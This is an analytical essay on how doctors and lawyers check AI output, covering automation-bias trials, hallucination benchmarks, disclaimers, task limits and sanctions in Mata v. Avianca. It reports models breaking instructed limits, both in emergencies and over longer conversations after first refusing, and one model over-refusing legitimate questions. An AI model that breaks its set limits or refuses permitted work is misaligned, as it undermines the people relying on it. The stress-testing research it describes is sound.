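The figures also vary widely with the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it first published a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then revised the figure to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at about 50%. The gap is so large that the two companies were presumably counting different things.

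Even accurate results from a general test reveal little about how a model will perform on a given professional task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 guess about equally often on the general test. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* compares them on 120 legal tasks, such as reviewing a set of contracts before a company changes hands, and checks each result against the documents the model received. At maximum effort, Astra made 0.06 material hallucinations per task, meaning ones that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, while Fable made 0.75, more than ten times as many.

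Even Astra met all of the graders' criteria on only 15% of the legal tasks, although it met 94% of the individual criteria. Its fabrications were too rare to explain many of these failures. A lawyer reviewing such work would therefore mostly be looking for points the model missed or got wrong, which a search for fake citations wouldn't find.

For the same reason, a hospital can't infer from any of these scores how often its own drafting tool leaves out an allergy.

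### The trial in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the best-known trial of whether doctors notice a language model's errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran the trial between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could use both conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

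The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received error-free recommendations. The other received recommendations with clinically significant errors, which the researchers had deliberately inserted in three of the six cases. The physicians didn't have to consult the recommendations, but about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who didn't know who was in which group scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

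The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

The two average scores differ by 11.6 points, but the researchers report an adjusted difference of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. In a trial this small, chance can easily put slightly stronger physicians, or more of the easier cases, into one group, so researchers use a statistical model to estimate and remove such effects. Because the adjusted gap is larger than the raw one, the group that did worse probably had a small advantage to begin with. For example, if the physicians with flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others had everyone received the same advice, the errors must have lowered their scores by 14 points to leave them 11.6 behind.

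The average also doesn't show how much each error lowered scores, because half of the flawed group's cases contained no errors. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, the whole gap came from the other three, where flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points per case.

The 28-point figure is not an estimate of the effect of an AI error in a hospital, because the cases were invented and the researchers chose the errors. Current models are also wrong in far fewer than half of cases. But rarer errors could make doctors less careful, since a doctor who has seen two hundred good answers in a row has less reason to suspect the next one than a doctor who has just seen three bad answers out of six.

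### Wrong information or too much trust

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. One group had correct advice and the other had incorrect advice, so it is unsurprising that the second group did worse. A textbook with errors on three pages might have misled them just as badly. To show that the physicians trusted the advice too much because it came from a machine, researchers would need a group that received the same wrong advice from another source, such as a senior colleague. The trial also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the physicians did worse with the flawed recommendations than they would have done alone.

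The objection is right about what the trial can prove. It matters less for who should answer for the work, because the patient is in the same danger whether her doctor trusted the model too much or didn't know enough to spot the error. But it matters a great deal for the remedy, because a doctor who is too trusting may need a warning, while one who lacks the knowledge needs an independent source.

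Other studies suggest that excessive trust is at least part of the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. This experiment didn't involve a human adviser either, but a lack of information doesn't explain the experts' mistakes well, because the evidence against each wrong suggestion was in the mammogram itself.

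*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below the baseline. The paper also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

An experiment outside medicine suggests that effort, as well as trust, affects whether people correct an AI's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions they were told came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the effect of extra work. The participants had no professional licence to lose, so a doctor might take more trouble over corrections,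 but she also has less time.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six cases with or without the warnings. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. The warning group first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. For each case, they then saw a coloured traffic light and a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy, averaged across three language models of different families.

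The physicians with warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Since both groups received the same flawed recommendations, the result shows that wrong advice does less damage when something prompts a doctor to examine it. It doesn't settle the dispute with Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because the doctor also learns from a red light that three other models doubt the answer. The trial also can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The true benefit could be anywhere from very small to about as large as the harm measured in the first trial.

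A traffic light can help the doctor spot a wrong answer only when the other models give a different one. If all three make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light and has more reason to accept the wrong answer.

### What reviewers miss in drafts

The junior doctor approves a letter that somebody else has drafted, which is a different task from diagnosing a case. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study closer to her situation. Twenty primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians.

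In another study, oncology specialists found an average of 47.8% of the errors that researchers had inserted into simulated discharge summaries, according to Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, found 97.8%. Models detected errors such as wrong chemotherapy regimens and mismatched laboratory values. A program that finds twice as many errors as a specialist and doesn't get tired is a serious alternative to a specialist's signature as a safeguard. The hospital would still have to test it on omissions, which may be harder to find than a wrong dose.

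Doctors have done better when the evidence was easy to see. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI in infectious diseases, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians, who could check the tracing themselves, accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the junior doctor, with only the draft on her screen, is more like the physicians who approved messages.

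Omissions also occur in real practice. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) was a randomised trial of 238 outpatient physicians, who used one of two AI scribes or none. Physicians reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most commonly omissions or wrong pronouns, according to 24x7's *Evidence grows, AI scribe accuracy concerns remain*. They also reported one mild patient safety event. These reports include only errors that someone noticed, so the true number was probably higher.

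### When review makes the result worse

Even a reviewer who catches most errors can do more harm than good, because she may also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *o* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overturns. After her review, the share of correct answers is

*p*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

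The first part is the correct answers she leaves alone, and the second is the errors she puts right. Without review the share is *p*, so review improves accuracy only if

(1 − *p*)*c* > *po*.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and its reviewer corrects 60% of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. She corrects 30 of the wrong ones and overturns 47.5 of the right ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.25%. To avoid lowering accuracy, she would have to correct at least 95% of the errors or overturn no more than about 3.2% of the correct answers.

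With a model that is right only 80% of the time, the same reviewer would raise accuracy to 88%, because she would have more errors to correct and fewer right answers to spoil. As models improve, a professional has to become more selective about overruling them just to avoid lowering accuracy.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, while the model alone scored higher than doctors who used it. These doctors weren't reviewing a finished answer, and many may not have known how to use the tool well. But they would have scored higher if they had submitted what a well-prompted model wrote. The Swedish breast screening trial is also a reason not to assume that more human review always helps.

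The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If a model's uncorrected error does ten times as much harm as one the reviewer introduces, the 30 corrections in the example prevent far more harm than the 47.5 mistakes cause. A hospital should therefore consider how much harm each kind of error does as well as how many errors there are.

The two rates also depend on the task. In a diagnosis, a doctor can easily change a right answer to a wrong one. In a discharge letter, she has little reason to delete a correctly recorded allergy, so *o* is probably close to zero and almost any check improves the letter. The argument against review is much weaker for the junior doctor's letters than for diagnoses, and her main problem is that she misses too many of the model's errors.

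### Loss of skill

A reviewer's ability to catch errors can change over time. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted the AI's wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced radiologists did. If doctors get less practice working without AI, fewer of them may be able to resist its wrong suggestions.

The clearest evidence that skills can fade comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that highlights possible polyps on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards.

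The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. Spotting polyps is also a different skill from checking a text. Evidence of this kind is scarcer for language models. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may accept fluent answers too early and get less practice forming their own list of diagnoses, but it bases this warning mostly on surveys and viewpoints.

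The worry is still reasonable for the discharge letter. A doctor who has written several hundred letters knows they should mention allergies, changes to medicines and follow-up, and she may notice when one of these is missing. A doctor who has only approved drafts may assume a letter should contain whatever the draft does. Hospitals could have new doctors write some letters themselves, as pilots practise flying by hand, but this would use time the tool was meant to save.

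### What checking costs

Whether a check is worth the time depends on how many errors it finds. If, as before, one draft in 200 leaves out an allergy and each check takes four minutes, a doctor who catches 60% of the omissions spends about 22 hours checking drafts for each one she finds. At €60 an hour, that costs the hospital about €1,300.

Suppose also that one missed allergy in 20 leads to an injury that costs €50,000 in treatment and compensation. Each missed allergy costs €2,500 on average, so the check pays for itself. If the vendor improves the tool until only one letter in 2,000 leaves out an allergy, and the doctor is still just as good at catching them, each catch takes about 220 hours and costs more than €13,000. On these figures, the check no longer pays for itself.

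These numbers are invented, and they leave out other mistakes that the same four minutes can reveal, such as a wrong dose. A patient may also reasonably care more about an injury than its cost in euros suggests. Even so, the more reliable a tool becomes, the more human time it takes to find each remaining error, and the stronger the case for spending that time on the riskiest letters.

AI can also save less time than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer over them. This can be good for the patient, but it is a problem for a hospital that has already cut staff in the expectation of faster work, because the doctors can then make up the time only by checking less.

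Some work takes almost no effort to check. A program can verify a formal mathematical proof without anyone reading it, and a much simpler program can compare the allergies in a letter with those in the record. A hospital should use people to check what such programs can't, such as whether an allergy mentioned only in the nursing notes is real.

### Tracing claims to their sources

If people correct fewer errors when correction takes effort, a tool that makes checking easier should help. A drafting tool could link every statement in a letter to the chart entry that supports it. The doctor could then check a dose with one click instead of searching through a five-day record.

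The evidence that a model's explanations help professionals catch its errors is poor. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when each recommendation came with a visual explanation. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A link to a source differs because it can lead a doctor to a chart entry that contradicts the model's answer. But it helps only if the doctor opens it, and the case for links is still partly an inference from studies of effort and verification.

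Links don't help with omissions, so the tool has to list the important chart entries missing from the letter, such as "reaction to amoxicillin, day 2", so that the junior doctor can decide whether to add them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors could also form their own view before they look at the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this order with the reverse, using 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to compare its answers with the physician's. Some physicians saw the AI's assessment first. Others wrote down their own, then saw the AI's and could revise what they had written.

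Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered before them and 82% when it answered after them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI answered first.

This result may not count against judging first, because the AI alone scored 87%, so physicians who followed it closely usually did well. The trial didn't plant errors, so it can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. Judging first also reveals what the AI changed. In the group that wrote down their own answers first, the AI's second opinion improved the score for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. A hospital that recorded both answers could find out whether its tool was helping, and for which patients.

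The order also affects the AI's answers. The physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system was supposed to ignore them when making its own assessment. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI's second opinion was probably in part a repetition of the physician's own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found the same tendency in 21 model variants tested on 61 published cases. Adding an expert's reasoning to the prompt made the models include the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, while adding misleading reasoning made them include it 5.4 points less often.

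The doctor should therefore write down her view and keep it out of the prompt until the model has answered. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, where cases took a little over ten minutes, physicians who went first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half longer excluding those who didn't follow the instructions. Writing a whole discharge letter first would defeat the purpose of the tool. But before she opens the draft, the junior doctor could spend a minute listing what the letter must contain, such as allergies, new medicines and follow-up, and then check the draft for each item.

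### Planting test errors

A hospital could occasionally insert a known error into a draft letter and check whether the doctor corrects it. Software would remove any error the doctor missed before the letter went out. Researchers have already used this method to measure how many errors professionals miss. If a hospital planted 40 errors and its doctors caught 24, it could estimate a catch rate of 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The hospital would then know how much protection its doctors' signatures provide, but none of the rules for clinicians requires it to measure this.

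Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. People tend to miss things that they rarely see. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that volunteers searching images for objects, as airport security staff do, missed a far larger share of targets when only 1% or 2% of the images contained one than when half did. Several attempts to correct this failed, but after a short period of retraining with frequent targets and immediate feedback, the volunteers kept up their performance for a time when targets became rare again.

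Reading a letter differs from searching an image, so a hospital would have to test whether the effect carries over. It would also have to tell its doctors about the practice and keep the results out of disciplinary files, or they might put their effort into recognising the tests. The mammogram experiment suggests that errors should be planted early, since ten correct suggestions in a row were enough to establish the system's credibility.

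### Limiting the workload

All of these methods take time, and people skip checks when they are busy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that when people have a lot to think about, they are especially likely to accept automated advice without verifying it. This supports limiting workload in general, but it doesn't show how many letters one hospital doctor can check.

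The hospital can set an initial limit on how many letters a doctor checks, based on how long each check takes. At seven minutes each, the junior doctor can check only four of her eleven letters in half an hour. The hospital could give her more time, give the other seven to someone else, or have software pick out the patients with allergies and new medicines so that she checks their letters first. It could then plant errors in the letters at different workloads and lower the limit if she misses more of them on busy evenings.

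## Whether task limits and disclaimers hold in use

Doctors miss many of a model's errors. Restricting models to low-stakes tasks can reduce the resulting harm, but only if the model stays within the limit and staff don't turn to a different tool. A disclaimer protects only readers who see it and act on it.

### Instructions to the model

The easiest way to limit a model is to tell it what not to do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tried this with 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They instructed both models to support a health professional's decisions without issuing specific directives, in line with the FDA's criteria for unregulated software. They asked about preventive care and five emergencies, including sepsis and a stroke, and ran each scenario five times.

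All the final answers about preventive care stayed within the limit. In the emergencies, every GPT-4 answer and 52% of Llama-3 answers went beyond it by giving a specific diagnosis or treatment. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates.

These failures were not obviously bad for patients. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, and following the instructions by refusing to mention adrenaline to someone treating anaphylactic shock would have been worse for the patient. Their verdict seems a little generous, because in one of their examples Llama-3 suggested aspirin for an acute stroke, which can make things worse if the cause is a bleed. Still, the instruction failed in the situations where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

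Some later models follow such instructions much better. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models assigned narrow roles, such as scheduling medical appointments, would refuse questions outside those roles. Across 21 roles, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused between 95% and 99.9% of the plainly off-topic questions. When the researchers disguised the questions as part of the job, GPT-5's refusal rate fell to 63%, while the other two stayed above 95%. Smaller models often did far worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 8% of the undisguised questions, so a hospital that picks a small model to save money may also get one that is less likely to stay within its assigned role.

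The test was easier than hospital work in one respect, because the off-topic questions came from exams in unrelated subjects. A scheduling assistant should easily recognise that algebra is outside its role. This is harder to recognise with a clinical question that a patient might well ask while booking, such as "Should I take my blood thinner on the morning of the appointment?"

### Longer conversations

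A model may also refuse a question at first and answer it two messages later. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, ran 500 scripted conversations with each of eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In each conversation, a user described a serious illness, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, said they planned to treat it without a doctor, and asked for guidance on medicines. The user then asked two follow-up questions with the same aim but different wording.

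The models gave guidance the user could act on in 26% of their first answers and 63% of their second. In 61% of the conversations that began with a safe answer, the models later gave such guidance. The rate ranged from 24% for Grok 4.3 to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched those of two physicians for 94% of answers in a random sample of 400 conversations.

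Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore did worst in Jamil and Schmitt's test, although it refused more off-topic questions than any other leading model in the test by Lei and colleagues. These results are compatible because Lei and colleagues gave each model an explicit role and asked one question at a time, whereas Jamil and Schmitt gave no instructions and so measured only the limits that developers had trained into the models. A good score on one kind of limit evidently does not reliably predict a good score on another.

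An answer could be right and still count as "unsafe" in this test. Naming a suitable antibiotic counted as unsafe even if the answer also included strong advice to see a doctor, and such an answer might be better than a refusal for someone who really can't reach one. But if a company promises that its chatbot won't advise on treatment, testing only the first answers isn't enough to show that the promise holds.

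Mental health support has a similar problem. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) tested seven freely downloadable models in a Chinese setting. In the 120 scenarios about staying within one's competence and referring people elsewhere, the models broke the ethical standard in 15% of first replies. When the first reply was acceptable, they broke it later in 55% of cases.

Chatbot users, especially worried patients, often ask repeated questions. A hospital should therefore test whole conversations to find out whether its limit holds.

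### How often disclaimers appear

A model that gives medical advice could at least warn the reader. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 common medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models.

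The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure is the average of four models. Even in 2022, warnings were often missing where a wrong answer could easily harm a reader who followed it. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 81% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

The decline in disclaimers also overstates the loss of caution. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. They did not count recommendations to see a doctor, which the referral study described earlier found that models almost always give for the most urgent questions. Such a recommendation is arguably more useful to a patient than a reminder that the model is an AI. Sharma and colleagues also reached the models through the interfaces that developers offer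 to programmers, so they would have missed any permanent notice on a chatbot's website.

The paper reports a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit its other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, included a disclaimer for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. The average across the four models should therefore be about 10%.

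The decline for written questions is still large enough that a hospital can't count on the model to write a warning. If California's law requires one on a message, ordinary software should add it.

### What readers do with a warning

A good warning makes readers reject more wrong answers without making them reject right ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested whether warnings can do this in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and could then change their answers. The researchers deliberately made about half of the advice wrong. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

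Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, those without the reminder followed wrong advice 56% of the time, and those with it still did so 44% of the time. On this task, the reminder therefore prevented about a fifth of the mistakes that people would have made by following wrong advice. People who saw it also accepted right advice slightly more often (71% against 66%), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

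The same reminder didn't clearly help when participants estimated how many beans were in a jar. It made them less likely to adopt a bad estimate nearly unchanged (21% with the reminder, 32% without), but they also seemed less willing to adopt a good one (39% with, 47% without). The second difference may be due to chance, but a hospital would want to rule out such a side effect.

A more informative warning wasn't better. Bo and colleagues gave another group advice in which coloured highlighting marked the words where GPT-4o's uncertainty was highest. On the logic questions, these participants rejected wrong advice 62% of the time, but their acceptance of right advice fell to 52%, a drop that could again be due to chance.

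The conditions in this experiment made the reminder more likely to work. Participants had already worked on each question, could earn a bonus for correct answers, and saw the reminder only four times. A doctor who sees the same line under every answer for a year will probably stop reading it. The logic questions also contained all the information needed to find the right answer, unlike an AI explanation of a patient's biopsy.

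Studies closer to medicine provide weaker evidence. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 exchanges with a medical chatbot. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants said they would seek a second opinion. Over a third thought a wrong answer about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate. But the researchers did not vary the disclaimers independently of the accuracy and tone of the advice, so the disclaimers' effect is hard to isolate.

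In *The Transparency Trap*, a small study of 52 participants, Todkar (2026) found no significant difference between disclaimers in different positions. Some readers took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. These findings are only tentative because participants rated the disclaimer's influence on themselves, and even when there was no disclaimer, they gave an average of 3.1 out of 5, almost as high as when there was one. People evidently can't report this influence reliably, so researchers need to measure what readers do instead.

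### Unapproved tools

Even if a model respected every limit, a doctor could still open another one on her phone. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* describes a December 2025 survey of 518 health professionals, including administrators. Of these, 40% had encountered an unauthorised AI tool in their organisation and 17% had used one (15% of doctors and 19% of administrators). One in ten respondents had used such a tool for direct patient care, which would be more than half of those who had used one.

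The true rates could be higher, since people don't always admit to breaking their employer's rules. But Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey, sells AI tools to hospitals and benefits if unauthorised ones look like a serious problem. Another Wolters Kluwer survey, *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, found that 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses use generative AI every day. Those figures include approved tools, but they show how strong a habit any ban now has to overcome.

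Surveys of doctors' AI use mostly don't record whether the tool was approved. The American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* found that 17% of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis in 2026, up from 12% in 2024. In 2026, 39% used it to summarise medical research and 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) gives the sample as nearly 1,700. The 81% in its headline is the share of physicians whose organisation uses AI in some capacity, while 72% reported at least one specific use.

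In a larger survey of 3,151 US physicians by the professional network Doximity, literature search (35%) and note-taking (29%) also ranked ahead of complex diagnosis, according to HIT Consultant. A wrong discharge instruction can be as dangerous as a wrong diagnosis, and doctors often search the literature to decide how to treat a patient, so these results don't show that most doctors keep to low-stakes work.

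*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, by Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, analysed written answers from a survey of 357 Swedish physicians in the winter of 2023–24. Some physicians volunteered that they used chatbots as a colleague or second opinion, including for differential diagnoses and rare cases. The European Union requires software to have a safety assessment before anyone uses it for such purposes, and general chatbots have not had one. The survey did not ask about this practice directly, so the answers can't show how common it was.

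### From search engine to clinical decisions

OpenEvidence, a medical search engine that answers doctors' questions from published research and cites its sources, is an example of how a tool's role can grow. Looking up a paper sounds low-stakes. DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* attributes the tool's success to physicians choosing it themselves rather than hospitals installing it. Its use therefore spread faster than hospitals' oversight of it.

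OpenEvidence counted almost two-thirds of US physicians as active users by May 2026, according to an NBC News report excerpted in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. A researcher examining 90 million queries told NBC that 60% of searches concerned how to make clinical decisions. The company now advertises its product for "high-stakes clinical decisions at the point of care".

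The tool has also moved beyond search and can now write discharge notes and put the reasoning behind a medical decision directly into the patient's record. Since April 2026, a partnership with another company has automated requests for insurers to approve prescriptions, including appeals against refusals. A doctor could get a recommendation, its written justification and the insurer's paperwork from the same source. This weakens one of the safeguards in the rules for clinicians. The Federation of State Medical Boards wants doctors to have their own reasons for following a model's advice, but if the tool writes the rationale in a doctor's notes, the record no longer shows whether she had any.

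None of this proves that the wider role harms patients. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) had the tool judge how urgently patients needed care in 60 written cases, and its mistakes leaned towards caution. On the same test, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for the public, had rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health has no real safeguards against use beyond its stated purpose and that the FDA should intervene.

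The evidence on OpenEvidence is still uneven, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations. A hospital that approved OpenEvidence two years ago for looking up papers would need to evaluate it again for what it does now. That is difficult if a hospital never approved it and doctors use it on their own accounts.

### Bans and hidden use

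Supporters of task limits can reply that a limit can reduce harm even if some people break it. Suppose a hospital's doctors would ask a general chatbot 1,000 clinical questions a month, and a ban reduced this to 300. If all the questions were equally risky, the ban would prevent 70% of the harm.

But the remaining questions may be riskier, because doctors would ask them in secret. Nobody would train the doctors to use the chatbot, and nobody would log its answers or notice a pattern of errors. If a hidden question were twice as likely to cause harm as an open one, the ban would still prevent 40% of the harm. The ban would increase harm overall only if hidden questions were more than 3.3 times as dangerous. That seems unlikely for most uses, although the calculation ignores patients whom a good answer would have helped.

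Some doctors already consult models about diagnoses in the safer order, forming their own view first and then asking the model what they missed. Participants in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of German doctors training in general practice, typically described working this way. One said they were open to being inspired by the model but not persuaded. People tend to describe their own habits favourably. Even so, a hospital that bans AI diagnosis can't teach or supervise this way of using it.

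Staff may have less reason to break the rules if the hospital gives them useful approved tools. According to Library Learning Space, the Wolters Kluwer survey found that doctors and administrators choose tools for speed and efficiency, and that they may turn to unapproved ones when they lack approved alternatives. Wolters Kluwer sells such alternatives, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But Petersson and colleagues, who studied physicians' own accounts, also found them compensating for gaps in their hospitals' systems, and recommend against relying on prohibition alone.

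### Limits built into the software

A written rule depends on everyone remembering and following it, whereas an access control limits what a tool can read or do, whatever the user asks. For example, a hospital can block a drafting tool from sending prescriptions, so that neither a careless doctor nor a misbehaving model can send one through it. But access controls cover only the tools the hospital runs. They can't stop a doctor from typing a patient's symptoms into another tool on her phone, so they work best alongside an approved tool that she would rather use.

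Developers can also restrict the form of the output. *Checkup2Action* (2026) describes a system that turns medical check-up results into cards telling the patient what to do next, when to do it and which hospital department to consult. Its instructions forbid diagnoses, treatment plans and drug regimens, and the system also enforces a fixed format and checks each card after the model writes it. The final check is still necessary because a drug dose could appear in a free-text field, though not in one that accepts only a department name.

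Such checks need to run before anyone sees the text. In the study by Weissman and colleagues, Llama-3 at first displayed some forbidden advice about preventive care, then quickly replaced it with an apology. A separate filter appears to have removed advice that the instruction had failed to prevent, but only after the user could read some of it. About half of the model's emergency answers still reached the user with forbidden advice.

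Better instructions can help too, if the hospital tests them. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the model's role after each question, one version of Llama refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still answered 98% of legitimate ones. But with the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered only 57% of legitimate questions, down from 97%. Refusing that many ordinary questions would give staff another reason to use their phones.

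The evidence therefore favours limits that software enforces over those that depend on a model's instructions, a general disclaimer or a staff policy. This is mostly an inference from how often the weaker limits fail, since these studies don't compare hospitals that use different kinds of limit. For the discharge letter, the hospital could let the model describe the patient's stay but have ordinary software copy the allergy list and current medicines from her record into fields the model can't change. Those fields would then match her record even if the model ignored its instructions and the junior doctor signed without reading.

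## Whom courts, juries and regulators hold to account

Software that copies the allergy list into a discharge letter would prevent one kind of error, but others will still reach patients and clients, and someone then has to decide who pays and whom to discipline. Courts have made this decision most often about lawyers. When a chatbot invents a court case, the lawyer's opponent has good reason to look it up, and anyone with a legal database can show that it doesn't exist.

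### The duty to check a filing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document for a US federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule, which is decades older than language models, normally makes her firm jointly responsible for a breach.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to AI. Lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use, protect clients' confidential information and supervise colleagues who use AI. They may not bill a client for hours that the tool saved. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts by reading them herself doesn't necessarily have to read every contract it summarises, but she must check the citations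 in anything she submits to a court. Most states have adopted the association's model rules in some form, but the opinion is only advisory, and state courts and disciplinary bodies enforce the rules.

Some courts have since made the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers can't satisfy such a rule just by switching from a chatbot to a specialised research tool. The library cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those were tools from 2024, and current ones may do better.

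### From *Mata v. Avianca* to two thousand cases

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research because the firm's database subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the brief. The colleague hadn't read the cases it cited, at least six of which did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written these too.

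In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made the lawyers write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge punished them for failing as gatekeepers and for standing by their original mistake instead of correcting the record, as well as for the mistake itself.

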